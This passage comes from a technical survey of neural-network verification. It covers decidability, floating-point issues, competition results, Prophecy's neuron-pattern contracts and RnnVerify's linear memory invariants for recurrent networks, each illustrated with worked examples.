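Both functions are defined using the exponential function, so a query about such a network translates into a formula of real arithmetic with eˣ. These queries are therefore decidable if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. Isac and colleagues prove the converse: an algorithm that could verify all networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU would settle Tarski's problem. These networks multiply only by constants, but they can express products of variables because logarithms turn products into sums. The converse also relies on the fact that every formula of real arithmetic with eˣ is equivalent to one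 of the form "there exist numbers such that...", which is the form of a verification query.

The equivalence concerns networks that may use all four functions, so networks with only sigmoid neurons might be decidable even if Tarski's problem has a negative answer.

In practice, a small tolerance removes the difficulty. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether a network's output can reach 0, with an error of up to some small ε allowed, is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. The hard cases are outputs that just touch the limit or come arbitrarily close to it. Verifiers handle curved functions by enclosing them between straight lines, which works if the property holds with some margin.

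Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use the exponential function. Their attention layers calculate weights with softmax, which divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials, and multiply these weights by other values that depend on the input. For an input of fixed length, real arithmetic with eˣ can express all of this, so queries about such a transformer are decidable if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. This argument does not cover inputs of unlimited length, because no single formula of this kind can describe them.

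A language model that reads at most ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has finitely many inputs, so in principle a computer could decide any question about it by running it on all of them. But there are about 10⁴⁷ such inputs, so the obstacle for realistic transformers is the amount of computation, even when a question is decidable.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

So far we have assumed exact arithmetic, but computers run neural networks with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits (about seven in the common 32-bit format) and round off the rest. If a neuron adds 100,000,000 and 1 and then subtracts 100,000,000, the exact result is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, so the result is 0. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. The output of a network therefore depends on the order of its additions, which can differ between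 processors and software libraries.

Floating-point rounding affects proofs in two ways. First, the verifier's own rounding can make its bounds slightly too narrow, which it can avoid by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, say it handles rounding soundly when it runs on an ordinary processor. Second, rounding makes the deployed network compute a slightly different function from the exact network, so even a correct proof about the exact network may not apply to the deployed one.

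Ladner and colleagues describe the difficulties this caused for the competition. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample that violated the stated conditions by a small amount. This enlarged the region under examination, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has had to meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it themselves with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses its condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against tools that proved the property. The organisers acknowledge that their own run is also rounded, so this is a compromise that does not settle which answer is correct in borderline cases.

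A margin in the proof can absorb rounding errors. In the earlier example of a car in a crosswind, the network's contract requires |c + 2r′ − r| < 1.25. The sensor errors add up to 0.75, and the proof needs the total to stay below 2, which leaves no margin. If rounding changes c by up to 0.01, the total could exceed 2 and the induction fails. Proving the contract with 1.24 instead of 1.25 would repair the proof, but someone would still have to show that the rounding error in c is at most 0.01.

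Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. The organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. The highest count was 955, for a new tool called Agate, whose developer blames part of its poor result on a late bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second in the competition and had a count of zero.

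Houdini loses a true candidate, and perhaps others that relied on it, when a verifier wrongly reports a counterexample. If the verifier wrongly reports a proof, Houdini may return a false statement as an invariant, along with other statements whose proofs assume it. To catch false proofs, the competition includes problems with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these and received its only penalty on the same set, while PyRAT found 7.

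### What network verifiers handled in 2026

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, about 94%. The table shows its results on eight sets of problems. "Open" means that it gave no answer within the time limit, which was between 20 seconds and a few minutes for most problems.

| Problem set | Type of network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
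| Safety certificates for control systems | fully connected | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft advice | fully connected | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA image classifiers | fully connected | 575,000–1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | convolutional, with weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | residual | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
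| Classifiers trained for verification | convolutional | not stated | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGGNet-16 | convolutional | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGGNet-16, the largest network, is the only image classifier on which α,β-CROWN left no problem undecided, so the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The size of the region that a problem covers matters more. Each VGGNet-16 problem is to decide whether small changes to the pixels of a single photograph, in some cases to only one pixel, can alter its classification. In a small region most neurons are stable. The prover also had an average of 20 minutes for each of these problems.

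The choice of problems also affects the figures. The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems after removing those that simple bound propagation could solve. The problem set for classifiers trained for verification deliberately includes many that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

The competition also included small, simplified transformers that classify images. They have two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers replaced one standard operation with a simpler one to make verification easier. By comparison, language models in everyday use have billions of parameters.

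A prover that times out can leave many true properties unproved. Before proposing the classifiers trained for verification, one researcher tested six networks on 10,000 images each to see whether any small change to the pixels could alter a correct classification. For one network, α,β-CROWN proved that no such change exists for 60.28% of the images and ran out of time on another 14.33%. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. For a narrower version of the same network, the proved share was 66.04%, with 6.58% undecided, so the results do not establish which of the two is more robust.

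Some researchers accept weaker guarantees to avoid this problem. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that can handle larger networks because they estimate how likely a violation is instead of ruling it out. Such an estimate cannot replace a proof of consecution, which has to hold for every state that satisfies the invariant, including rare ones.

The safety certificates in the first row of the table come closest to what an inductive invariant needs. In each problem, the prover must decide whether a property holds throughout a bounded state space, including that the system never leaves the safe set in one step. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, but the systems have only two to six state variables, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

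## Prophecy: properties of feed-forward networks from neuron activations

A network verifier can check a contract, but someone has to supply the contract. Tools for programs base their guesses on the source text. For example, Houdini compares the fields of a class, and GPUVerify looks for loop counters that move at regular intervals. A trained network, however, is a list of weights, and an image classifier takes hundreds of pixel values as input. Comparisons between pixels are easy to generate, but we learn almost nothing about what a picture shows from knowing that one pixel is darker than another.

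Image classifiers also lack a specification. "The network outputs 3" is a simple statement about outputs, but nobody knows how to write its natural precondition, "the image shows a 3", as a formula over pixels. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, because people use machine learning when they cannot write down the definition, but they need the definition to verify what the machine has learned.

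Researchers usually get around this by taking an image with a known label and proving that small changes to its pixels do not alter the network's answer. Such proofs seldom cover new images. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured the distance between images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, as the largest difference in any one pixel, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Even the closest two images of the same digit were much more than 0.05 apart, the largest change in the 2021 competition's problems.

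### Neurons as the vocabulary

In 2019 Gopinath, Converse, Păsăreanu and Taly proposed building preconditions from the network's own neurons, and they later released the approach as a tool called Prophecy. For any input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so "neuron 7 is on and neuron 12 is off" is a statement about the input, even if nobody can say what it means in terms of pixels. Inputs that get the same answer often share part of their activation pattern, because training shapes the neurons to detect features that matter for the answer. A candidate contract might be that if neuron 7 is on and neuron 12 is off, the network answers 3.

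A precondition can require a neuron to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, so n neurons allow 3ⁿ preconditions. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 10¹⁴³. Houdini lists all its candidates, but no tool can list this many, so Prophecy has to pick out a few promising ones.

On/off conditions also suit the prover, because fixing whether a neuron is on or off makes its ReLU linear. The first hidden layer of the small network from the first section has two neurons, a₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Neuron a₁ is on when x₁ − x₂ > 0, and a₂ is off when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Each inequality cuts the plane along a straight line, so the inputs that satisfy both form a wedge. The wedge is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. This is because a linear inequality that holds at both ends of a segment also holds in between. Inside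 the wedge, a₁ equals x₁ − x₂ and a₂ equals 0, so the layer is linear there. The other three combinations of on and off give three more wedges, each with its own linear formulas.

The same argument works for the next layer once the first is fixed. If a₁ and a₂ are both on, the input to b₁ = ReLU(0.5a₁ − 0.2a₂) is

0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2(x₁ + x₂) = 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂,

so "b₁ is on" cuts the wedge along one more straight line. Continuing layer by layer, we find that fixing every neuron up to some layer defines a convex region of inputs on which the network is linear up to that layer.

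This can fail if the first layer is not fixed. The neuron b₁ is off for the inputs (2, 1) and (−1, −1) but on for (0.5, 0), which lies halfway between them.

Gopinath and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of contract. An input property fixes every earlier neuron that feeds into the neurons it mentions, so its region is convex. A layer property mentions only the neurons of one layer, and its region can consist of many convex pieces. "If b₁ is on, the network chooses class 1" is a layer property of the small network. It holds because b₁ is on only if a₁ > 0.4a₂, while b₂ = ReLU(−0.5a₁ + 0.1a₂) is on only if a₂ > 5a₁. These conditions cannot both be true, since a₁ and a₂ are never negative. So when b₁ is on, b₂ is off, and y₁ = b₁ is greater than y₂ = −b₁. This contract covers both (1, −1), where a₂ is off, and (1, 0), where a₂ is on, whereas an input property that fixes a₂ can cover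 only one.

### Relaxing the pattern of one input

Gopinath and colleagues give two methods for finding contracts. The first starts from a single input and finds an input property:

1. Run the network on an input that gets the desired answer, and record the full activation pattern. Ask the prover whether every input with this pattern gets the same answer. If not, add the desired answer to the precondition, where it becomes a linear condition on the input, and stop.
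2. Drop all the conditions on the last hidden layer and ask again. Continue with the layer before it, and so on, until the prover finds a counterexample. Put back the conditions on the layer dropped last, which is the critical layer.
3. Try dropping the critical layer's conditions one at a time. Leave out each one that the proof does not need.

In the small network, the input (1, −1) belongs to class 1, and its pattern is a₁ on, a₂ off, b₁ on, b₂ off. The conditions on b₁ and b₂ are unnecessary because "a₁ is on and a₂ is off" already implies class 1, as the first section showed. Dropping the conditions on a₁ and a₂ as well would leave no precondition, and (0, 1) is a counterexample. The first layer is therefore critical, and the proof needs both of its conditions. Without "a₁ is on", the precondition would allow the input (−1, 0), for which both outputs are 0. Without "a₂ is off", it would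 allow (4, 3), which belongs to class 2.

Like Houdini, this method shortens a list of conditions by repeatedly calling a prover. Houdini tries to prove its conditions and removes one when the prover fails, while this method assumes its conditions and removes one when the prover succeeds without it. After each removal, the contract covers all the inputs it did before, and possibly more. One pass over the critical layer is enough, because a condition the proof needs while others are present is still needed after those others are removed.

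Unlike in Houdini, the order of removal can change the result. Suppose a network has two neurons, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and answers "yes" if their sum is positive. For the input (1, 1), both neurons are on. If we drop the condition on x₁ first, we have to keep the other and get "if x₂ > 0, the answer is yes". The opposite order gives "if x₁ > 0, the answer is yes". Neither precondition can be shortened, and neither region contains the other. Houdini has a single best answer because two inductive sets can always be merged into a larger one. Two sufficient preconditions cannot always be merged into a shorter one, because the conditions they share may not be sufficient, and here they share none. Gopinath and colleagues write that the order within the critical layer does not matter, but this is true only in the sense that every order ends with a precondition that cannot be shortened.

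A timeout is less harmful here than in Houdini. A similar procedure by Geng, Wang and colleagues keeps a condition if the verifier returns no result within five minutes. The contract is still true, although it may cover fewer inputs than it could.

### Learning patterns from many inputs

Relaxation calls the prover at every step. The second method learns from data and leaves the prover until last:

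1. Run the network on many inputs. For each one, record which neurons in a chosen layer are on and whether the output has the desired property.
2. Train a decision tree on these records. Each branching point asks whether one neuron is on, so the path to each end of the tree is a list of on/off conditions.
3. Discard any path where some inputs have the property and others do not. Rank the rest by their support, which is the number of inputs that match the conditions.
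4. Ask the prover to confirm the best ones.

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons, a₁ and a₂, and five inputs. For (0, −1) and (1, −1), both in class 1, a₁ is on and a₂ is off. For (0, 1), in class 2, only a₂ is on. Both neurons are on for (1, 0), in class 1, and for (4, 3), in class 2, so no condition on these two neurons separates them. A tree that tests a₁ and then a₂ gives the true contract "if a₁ is on and a₂ is off, the class is 1". A tree that tests a₂ first would stop at "if a₂ is off, the class is 1", because the data contain no exception. That contract is false, but a prover is needed to find a counterexample such as (−1, 0).

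If the proof fails, the method narrows the precondition by adding a condition for every neuron in the layer that has the same state in all the supporting inputs. If this also fails, it fixes the whole layer to match one of those inputs. If there is still no proof, it discards the pattern. This method needs far fewer calls than relaxation, but each can still take a lot of computation. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking an extracted rule is as hard in the worst case as other queries about ReLU networks.

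### Results from 2019

Gopinath and colleagues tested relaxation on a small MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons. It produced 22 input properties. The one with the most support matched 3,904 of the 60,000 training images, but half matched fewer than 20, and one that fixed all 100 neurons matched a single image. Conditions on a single layer did better. Six of these patterns matched between 3,075 and 5,333 images each, and the training set has about 6,000 images of each digit. Reluplex, an early network verifier, served as the prover and found counterexamples to some of the MNIST candidates.

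The experiment on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, used one of its 45 networks and 384,221 inputs with known answers. Learning the trees took 45 seconds per layer and gave about 45,000 patterns in five layers. The paper describes the proof of one fifth-layer pattern for the advice "clear of conflict", with a support of 109,417. The proof took about five minutes, but only after the pattern was strengthened to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The strengthened pattern may match fewer inputs than the original. The only evidence for the other patterns is that the data contained no exceptions.

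They also turned this pattern into input properties by recording the state of every neuron up to the fifth layer for some of the inputs that matched it. This gave 3,600 properties, and Reluplex proved all of them in an average of one minute each. Other input patterns with high support remained unproved after 12 hours.

The fifth-layer pattern helped prove properties that people had written for ACAS Xu. One property requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove this directly. With the pattern as an intermediate step, it took two minutes to prove that all such inputs match the strengthened pattern and five to prove that the pattern implies the advice. Reluplex had failed to prove a second property after 12 hours. The pattern covered only 5,276 of the 7,618 training inputs relevant to that property, so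 the researchers divided the proof into many smaller checks and ran them in parallel. The checks based on the pattern finished within an hour, and the longest of the others took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

Network verifiers have become much faster since then, so these times reflect the limits of Reluplex as well as the difficulty of the contracts.

Some applications do not need a proof. For another MNIST network, the researchers selected patterns that predicted the answer for at least 98% of matching validation images. When an image matched one of these patterns, they skipped the remaining layers and returned the predicted answer. This cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

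### Prophecy in 2025 and related work

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a new version of the tool whose rules can also compare a neuron's value with a threshold, as in "neuron 3 is at most 1,778.3". This version uses a newer verifier, Marabou, and limits each proof to the ranges of values seen in the supporting data, both at the input and at the chosen layer. The proof therefore does not cover inputs that satisfy the rule but fall outside those ranges. If the proof fails, the tool tries again with the layer's values fixed to those of one supporting input. If that also fails, it fixes the input itself. This last attempt always succeeds, but it shows only what running the network once on that input would show.

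The demonstration uses an MNIST network whose last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5, with a support of 4,332, in 15 seconds. This rule concerns the final layer, which has one neuron for each digit. It requires the neuron for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and all the others except the neuron for 9 to be below that value. This comes close to restating the network's answer, so the quick proof is not surprising. A rule for the digit 2 in the layer before, with 15 on/off conditions and a support of 917, was much harder to prove. After 20 minutes, Marabou had proved that the network cannot classify matching inputs within the observed ranges as any digit from 4 to 9, but it had timed out on 0, 1 and 3.

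The researchers learned these rules from images that the network classified correctly, but the proofs cover only the network's output, not whether it is correct. Correctness depends on labels that people gave the images, and there is no formula for it.

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a much larger model trained on images with captions, to find rules for when it correctly tells cars from trucks. They recorded 263,168 values from one layer for each of 497 images. Prophecy found a rule with six thresholds that had no exceptions in the training data, but only 67% of the test images that matched it were classified correctly. The reported percentages imply a test set of 100 correctly and 49 wrongly classified images, so images picked at random would have been classified correctly just as often. With so many neurons and so few images, a decision tree can easily find thresholds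 that fit the training data by chance. Gopinath and colleagues think the rules show potential, but they did not try to prove them.

Most other uses of Prophecy since 2019 also rely on its rules as statistical evidence. Researchers have used the rules to flag a running network's probable errors, to detect inputs that an attacker has tampered with, and to choose test cases. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) also uses decision trees to learn rules from activation values, but its rules use conditions on the neurons of one layer to predict whether a neuron in the next layer is above or below a threshold.

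### How much the contracts cover

A proved contract is of little use if hardly any inputs meet its precondition. The 3,600 input properties for ACAS Xu came from 5,532 inputs, so on average each covered only one or two of them. Many layer patterns also covered few inputs. In the fifth layer, 776 patterns for the advice "weak left" had a combined support of 3,742, an average of fewer than five inputs each.

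Geng, Le and colleagues show that a single pattern can cover much more. They look for one pattern per digit across all layers of a network, whereas Prophecy looks for many patterns in one layer. The pattern consists of the neurons that have the same state in nearly all training images of the digit. The table shows how the result for the digit 1 depends on the definition of "nearly all".

| Training images that must agree on a neuron | Test images of a 1 that match (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that match |
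|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

A lower threshold adds more neurons to the pattern, so fewer images match. At a threshold of 99%, Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible input matching the pattern as a 1. This contract covers 84% of the test images of the digit 1. At 100%, the pattern was too general. Even for inputs close to one particular image, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong answers.

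Geng, Wang and colleagues extended these patterns by dropping conditions that the proof did not need. For the digit 0, they reduced a pattern from 751 conditions to 480, and the share of matching test images rose from 72% to 99%. This took 751 calls to the verifier. Dropping random groups of conditions took only 33 calls and left a pattern of 532 conditions that matched 93%. They also accept proofs limited to inputs near a reference image, so these figures may overstate what they proved about the whole input space.

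They estimate that the shorter pattern's region has about 10⁸ times the volume of the original. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so widening every pixel's range by 2.4% increases the volume that much. The share of real inputs that match the pattern is a more useful measure. On ACAS Xu, which has few enough input variables to map, their best pattern covered 32% of the region in which the network advises "weak left" for one type of head-on encounter, while boxes around three reference points covered 4%.

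This method does not yet scale to larger networks. Geng, Wang and colleagues estimated patterns for VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers they studied, but could not verify them. The competition's proofs for the similar VGGNet-16 covered far smaller regions.

The contracts can also be hard to understand, since a person cannot make sense of a list of 480 neurons. Geng, Wang and colleagues leave the meaning of individual neurons to future work. Input properties are easier to interpret when the inputs have a meaning. For ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues converted these properties into ranges of distance, angle and speed. They found, for example, that at a certain distance and certain angles, the network's advice was "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Experts on the system confirmed that this was correct and new to them. For MNIST, the same conversion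 gives a range for each pixel, which people can view only as a set of sample images.

Even for a large, readable region, the proof shows only how the network classifies the inputs in it. Geng, Le and colleagues suggest that their verified pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, but some of the inputs that match it may not look like anything to a person. The method can also find contracts for misclassifications. Gopinath and colleagues applied it to an image of a 1 that the network had classified as a 2, and obtained a region of images that the network misclassifies in the same way. They suggest that developers use such images to find the cause of the error and retrain the network.

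## RnnVerify: bounds on the memory of recurrent networks

The networks Prophecy analyzes process each input separately. A recurrent network, such as one that processes a voice recording slice by slice, carries a memory from one input to the next, so proofs about it need induction again. In 2020, Jacoby and colleagues built RnnVerify, which proposes bounds on this memory and uses a network verifier to check them.

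A memory unit stores the value of one neuron until the next step. Let z be the values that reach a layer from the layer below, and m the values in its memory units. The layer computes

h = ReLU(Wz + Hm + b),

and h then replaces m. Training fixes W, H and b, and every memory unit starts at 0. The matrix H sets how much each memory unit adds to each neuron, so one neuron's stored value can affect every neuron in its layer.

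### Unrolling and its cost

If a property concerns only the first five steps, we can turn the recurrent network into a feed-forward one by unrolling it. We make five copies, give each copy one of the five inputs, and connect the neurons of each copy to the next copy in place of the memory units. The feed-forward network computes exactly what the recurrent network does in those five steps, so a verifier's result for the first also applies to the second.

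Unrolling a recurrent network for k steps makes it about k times larger, and k can be in the hundreds for speech. Since the underlying queries are NP-complete, the verifier's running time may grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### One copy and a bound on its memory

RnnVerify keeps a single copy of the recurrent network, which Jacoby and colleagues call the snapshot network. It represents the network at one unspecified time step, t. The memory units become ordinary inputs, and t is an extra input. An invariant limits the values that the memory inputs can take at time t.

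The toy network from the first section outputs max(0, m + x), for x between −3 and 3, and stores the result as the new m. To show that the output stays below 16 for five steps, RnnVerify takes the invariant m ≤ 3(t − 1) and puts two queries to the verifier:

1. If m ≤ 3(t − 1), can the new stored value exceed 3t? If not, the bound still holds one step later.
2. If m ≤ 3(t − 1) and t is at most 5, can the output reach 16?

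As the first section showed, if the bound holds at one step, it also holds at the next, and it keeps the output at or below 15, so neither query has a counterexample. Initiation concerns only t = 1 and needs no query. The size of the two queries does not depend on how many steps the property covers.

Unlike unrolling, this method is incomplete, because the snapshot network allows any memory value within the bound, including values the recurrent network never stores. If the second query has no counterexample, the property is true, but a counterexample may mean either that the property is false or that the bound is too loose.

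### Searching for the slope

The invariant comes from the template m ≤ α(t − 1), so RnnVerify has to find the slope α. A slope that is too small gives a bound the network breaks, and the first query fails. A slope that is too large gives a bound that holds but does not imply the property, and the second query fails. The search therefore raises α after the first kind of failure and lowers it after the second, halving the remaining range each time. If we start with the range from −16 to 16, it goes like this:

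| Slope tried | Does the bound survive a step? | Largest output it allows in five steps | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No: the first input can take m to 3, and the bound allows 0 | – | Raise |
| 8 | Yes | 35 | Lower |
| 4 | Yes | 19 | Lower |
| 2 | No: the first input can take m to 3, and the bound allows 2 | – | Raise |
| 3 | Yes | 15 | Stop |

The counterexample for slope 4 is an artefact of the loose bound. It has m = 16 at the fifth step, when the network's memory can be at most 12.

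Any slope of at least 3 and below 3.25 would have worked. If no slope works, the range shrinks until it is negligible and the search stops without finding one. The user then does not know whether the property is false or whether proving it requires an invariant of a different form.

### When neurons share their memory

Binary search works because there is only one slope to adjust. Jacoby and colleagues use a network with two neurons in the same layer to show what changes when there are more. Each neuron reads both memory units:

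- new m₁ = ReLU(m₁ + m₂ − x);
- new m₂ = ReLU(−m₁ + m₂ + x).

The input x again lies between −3 and 3, and the property covers three steps. The memory values are never negative, so the task is to find upper bounds m₁ ≤ α₁(t − 1) and m₂ ≤ α₂(t − 1) that remain true after every step.

The new m₁ is at most α₁(t − 1) + α₂(t − 1) + 3, and this must not exceed α₁t. The inequality simplifies to

α₁ ≥ 3 + α₂(t − 1).

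The new m₂ is largest when m₁ is 0, so it is at most α₂(t − 1) + 3. This bound must not exceed α₂t, which requires α₂ ≥ 3.

Jacoby and colleagues start with α₁ = 8 and α₂ = 0. The first bound holds, but the second fails because m₂ can be positive. They then raise α₂ to 2. The first bound still holds, because at t = 3 the new m₁ is at most 16 + 4 + 3 = 23 and the bound allows 24, although they write that it becomes impossible to prove. The second neuron, however, needs α₂ = 3. With that value, the new m₁ at t = 3 can reach 16 + 6 + 3 = 25, so the first bound fails and α₁ has to rise to 9.

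Their general point is therefore correct, although the example's figures are slightly off. A bound on one neuron may help prove a bound on another, as supporting candidates do in GPU programs, so loosening the first bound can make that proof fail.

The required slope also depends on how many steps the property covers. With α₂ = 3, the inequality becomes α₁ ≥ 3t, so α₁ must be at least 9 for three steps and 60 for twenty. An invariant found for three steps may therefore be useless for four. The bound m₁ ≤ 1.5t(t − 1), combined with m₂ ≤ 3(t − 1), would avoid this because every step preserves the two bounds, regardless of the number of steps. But the first bound contains t², and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions.

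The same thing can happen when the two neurons are in different layers. In another of the paper's examples, the toy neuron feeds a second neuron, which adds the value it receives to its own memory. The aim is to show that the output stays below 60. After five steps, the second neuron's value is at most 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 = 45. Jacoby and colleagues bound its memory by 9(t − 1), which is true for all five steps but not inductive. At t = 4, the bound allows a memory of 27, and the first neuron can add 12, which gives 39 and exceeds the next step's bound of 36. The smallest slope that passes the inductive check at all five steps is 15, which allows a value of 75. If the output is simply the second neuron's value, the bound 9(t − 1) would prove that it stays below 60, but a linear bound that passes the inductive check would not.

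### Finding all the slopes together

RnnVerify finds the slopes of a layer in one calculation, using mixed-integer linear programming. This method minimises a given sum while satisfying a list of linear inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns include the slopes and whole numbers that record whether each ReLU is on or off. RnnVerify minimises the total of the upper slopes minus the total of the lower ones, which favours tight bounds.

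For the two-neuron network, the inequalities reduce to α₂ ≥ 3 and α₁ ≥ 3 + α₂(t − 1) for t = 1, 2 and 3. The smallest possible value of α₁ + α₂ is 12, with α₁ = 9 and α₂ = 3.

The solver needs a separate copy of the inequalities for each time step, so its work grows with the sequence length. But RnnVerify handles one layer at a time, using the bounds it has proved for earlier layers, and each problem is much smaller than an unrolled network. The network verifier then checks the resulting invariant.

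There is a single tightest choice of slopes, for much the same reason that Houdini has a single best answer. If two sets of slopes both pass the inductive check, we can combine them by keeping the tighter bound for each memory unit. A state within the combined bounds satisfies both original invariants, so the next state does too, and the combined bounds are also inductive. Houdini could find the slopes in the example if its list contained every whole-number slope from 0 to 10 for both neurons. It would remove the small ones over several rounds and stop with 9 and 3 as the tightest left.

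Therefore, if the tightest linear bounds do not imply the property, no other bounds from this template will. When its bounds fail to imply the property, RnnVerify uses the solver to search for tighter slopes, which can help only if the first slopes were not the tightest.

### Results on speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks to recognise which of 20 people is speaking. Each network has about 220 neurons, with one or two recurrent layers of 2, 4 or 8 memory units, followed by five ordinary layers. They chose 25 random inputs, each a list of 40 numbers that stays the same at every step. For every sequence length from 2 to 20 steps, they asked whether changing each number by at most 0.01 could make the second most likely speaker overtake the first at the last step. This gave 2,850 queries in total. A proof rules out a switch to the second speaker but not to the other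 18.

RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the properties, or 67%. The other 931 are inconclusive. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs it could handle at four sequence lengths, and its total over all 19 lengths.

| Memory units in the recurrent layers | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Total of 475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 2, then 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
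| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
| 4, then 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
| 4, then 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

RnnVerify's overall success rate was 67%, but it proved everything for the networks with two memory units per recurrent layer and only 13% for the network with eight. For that network, the number of inputs with a proof fell from 25 at two steps to 5 at three. Adding a second layer of two units did little harm, so the number of units per layer seems to matter more than the number of layers.

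RnnVerify finished on every query, with a median running time of 5.39 seconds and a maximum of 5,701 seconds, and spent 85% of its time checking invariants. A faster verifier would shorten these checks, but resolving the inconclusive queries would require stronger invariants.

Jacoby and colleagues compared RnnVerify with RNSVerify, a 2019 tool that uses unrolling, on a smaller network that RNSVerify could process. Both tools proved every property in the main comparison, but RNSVerify's running time increased much faster with the number of steps. On a separate query covering 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

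### Why linear bounds loosen over time

The template lets the bound grow by the same amount at every step, but Jacoby and colleagues observe that the values in a trained network usually do not keep growing. Suppose a neuron retains half of its memory at each step, so that the new m is ReLU(0.5m + x), with x between −3 and 3. If m is at most 6 at one step, it is at most 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6 at the next, so the constant bound "m ≤ 6" is inductive and holds for any number of steps.

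RnnVerify's template cannot express this bound, because α(t − 1) is 0 at t = 1. The first input can take m from 0 to 3, so α must be at least 3. The tightest bound the template can express is m ≤ 3(t − 1), which allows m to reach 57 at step 20. A template with an added constant, m ≤ α(t − 1) + β, could express m ≤ 6 with α = 0 and β = 6. Jacoby and colleagues conclude that the method needs more expressive invariants.

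The bounds are also loose because they treat each memory unit separately. In the two-neuron network, the memory is empty at the first step, so one neuron receives −x and the other x, and only one can be positive. Separate bounds allow both to be 3 at once. The errors build up, and after three steps the bound allows m₁ to reach 27, although its true maximum is 9.

### Sets that keep track of relations

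A more detailed description of the memory can record such relations. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues studied recurrent networks that neuroscientists use to model decision-making. According to Jacoby and colleagues, the method in that paper computes invariants as polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. The sides can slope, so a polytope can express a relation such as m₁ + m₂ ≤ 3, which separate bounds on m₁ and m₂ cannot.

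Other methods calculate the set of possible values one step at a time, without an invariant. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) do this in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* using star sets, which are defined by linear constraints. They report that the exact version of their method is 10 times faster than earlier tools, and that a version that may overestimate the sets is 100 to 5,000 times faster.

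*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies networks whose output becomes their next input. It uses hybrid zonotopes, which are sets that can consist of many separate convex pieces. The method can also work backwards from a given set, such as the unsafe states, to find all the starting states that lead there after a certain number of steps.

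The method doesn't unroll the network, but its description of the sets still grows with time. Each ReLU that could be either on or off at some step adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations. To limit this growth, the user chooses how many of these neurons to describe exactly. For each of the others, the method replaces the ReLU's graph with a triangle that contains it. If the neuron's input ranges from −a to b, the triangle has area ab/2, and the method keeps the exact description for the neurons with the largest triangles. In one example with ten hidden neurons, the computed set of possible states at the fifth step shrinks towards the exact set as the user allows more exact neurons.

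Zhang and Xu acknowledge that invariants scale better than unrolling, but point out that accumulated errors may leave the result inconclusive. Their exact sets avoid these errors but take more computation as the number of steps grows.

### Bound propagation and gated networks

RnnVerify handles only simple recurrent networks with ReLU, but many practical ones are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). At each step, an LSTM multiplies its old memory by a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1, and adds new information multiplied by another gate. The gates are sigmoid functions of the current input and the previous output, so a verifier for LSTMs has to bound products such as σ(x) · tanh(y), which form a curved surface over two variables.

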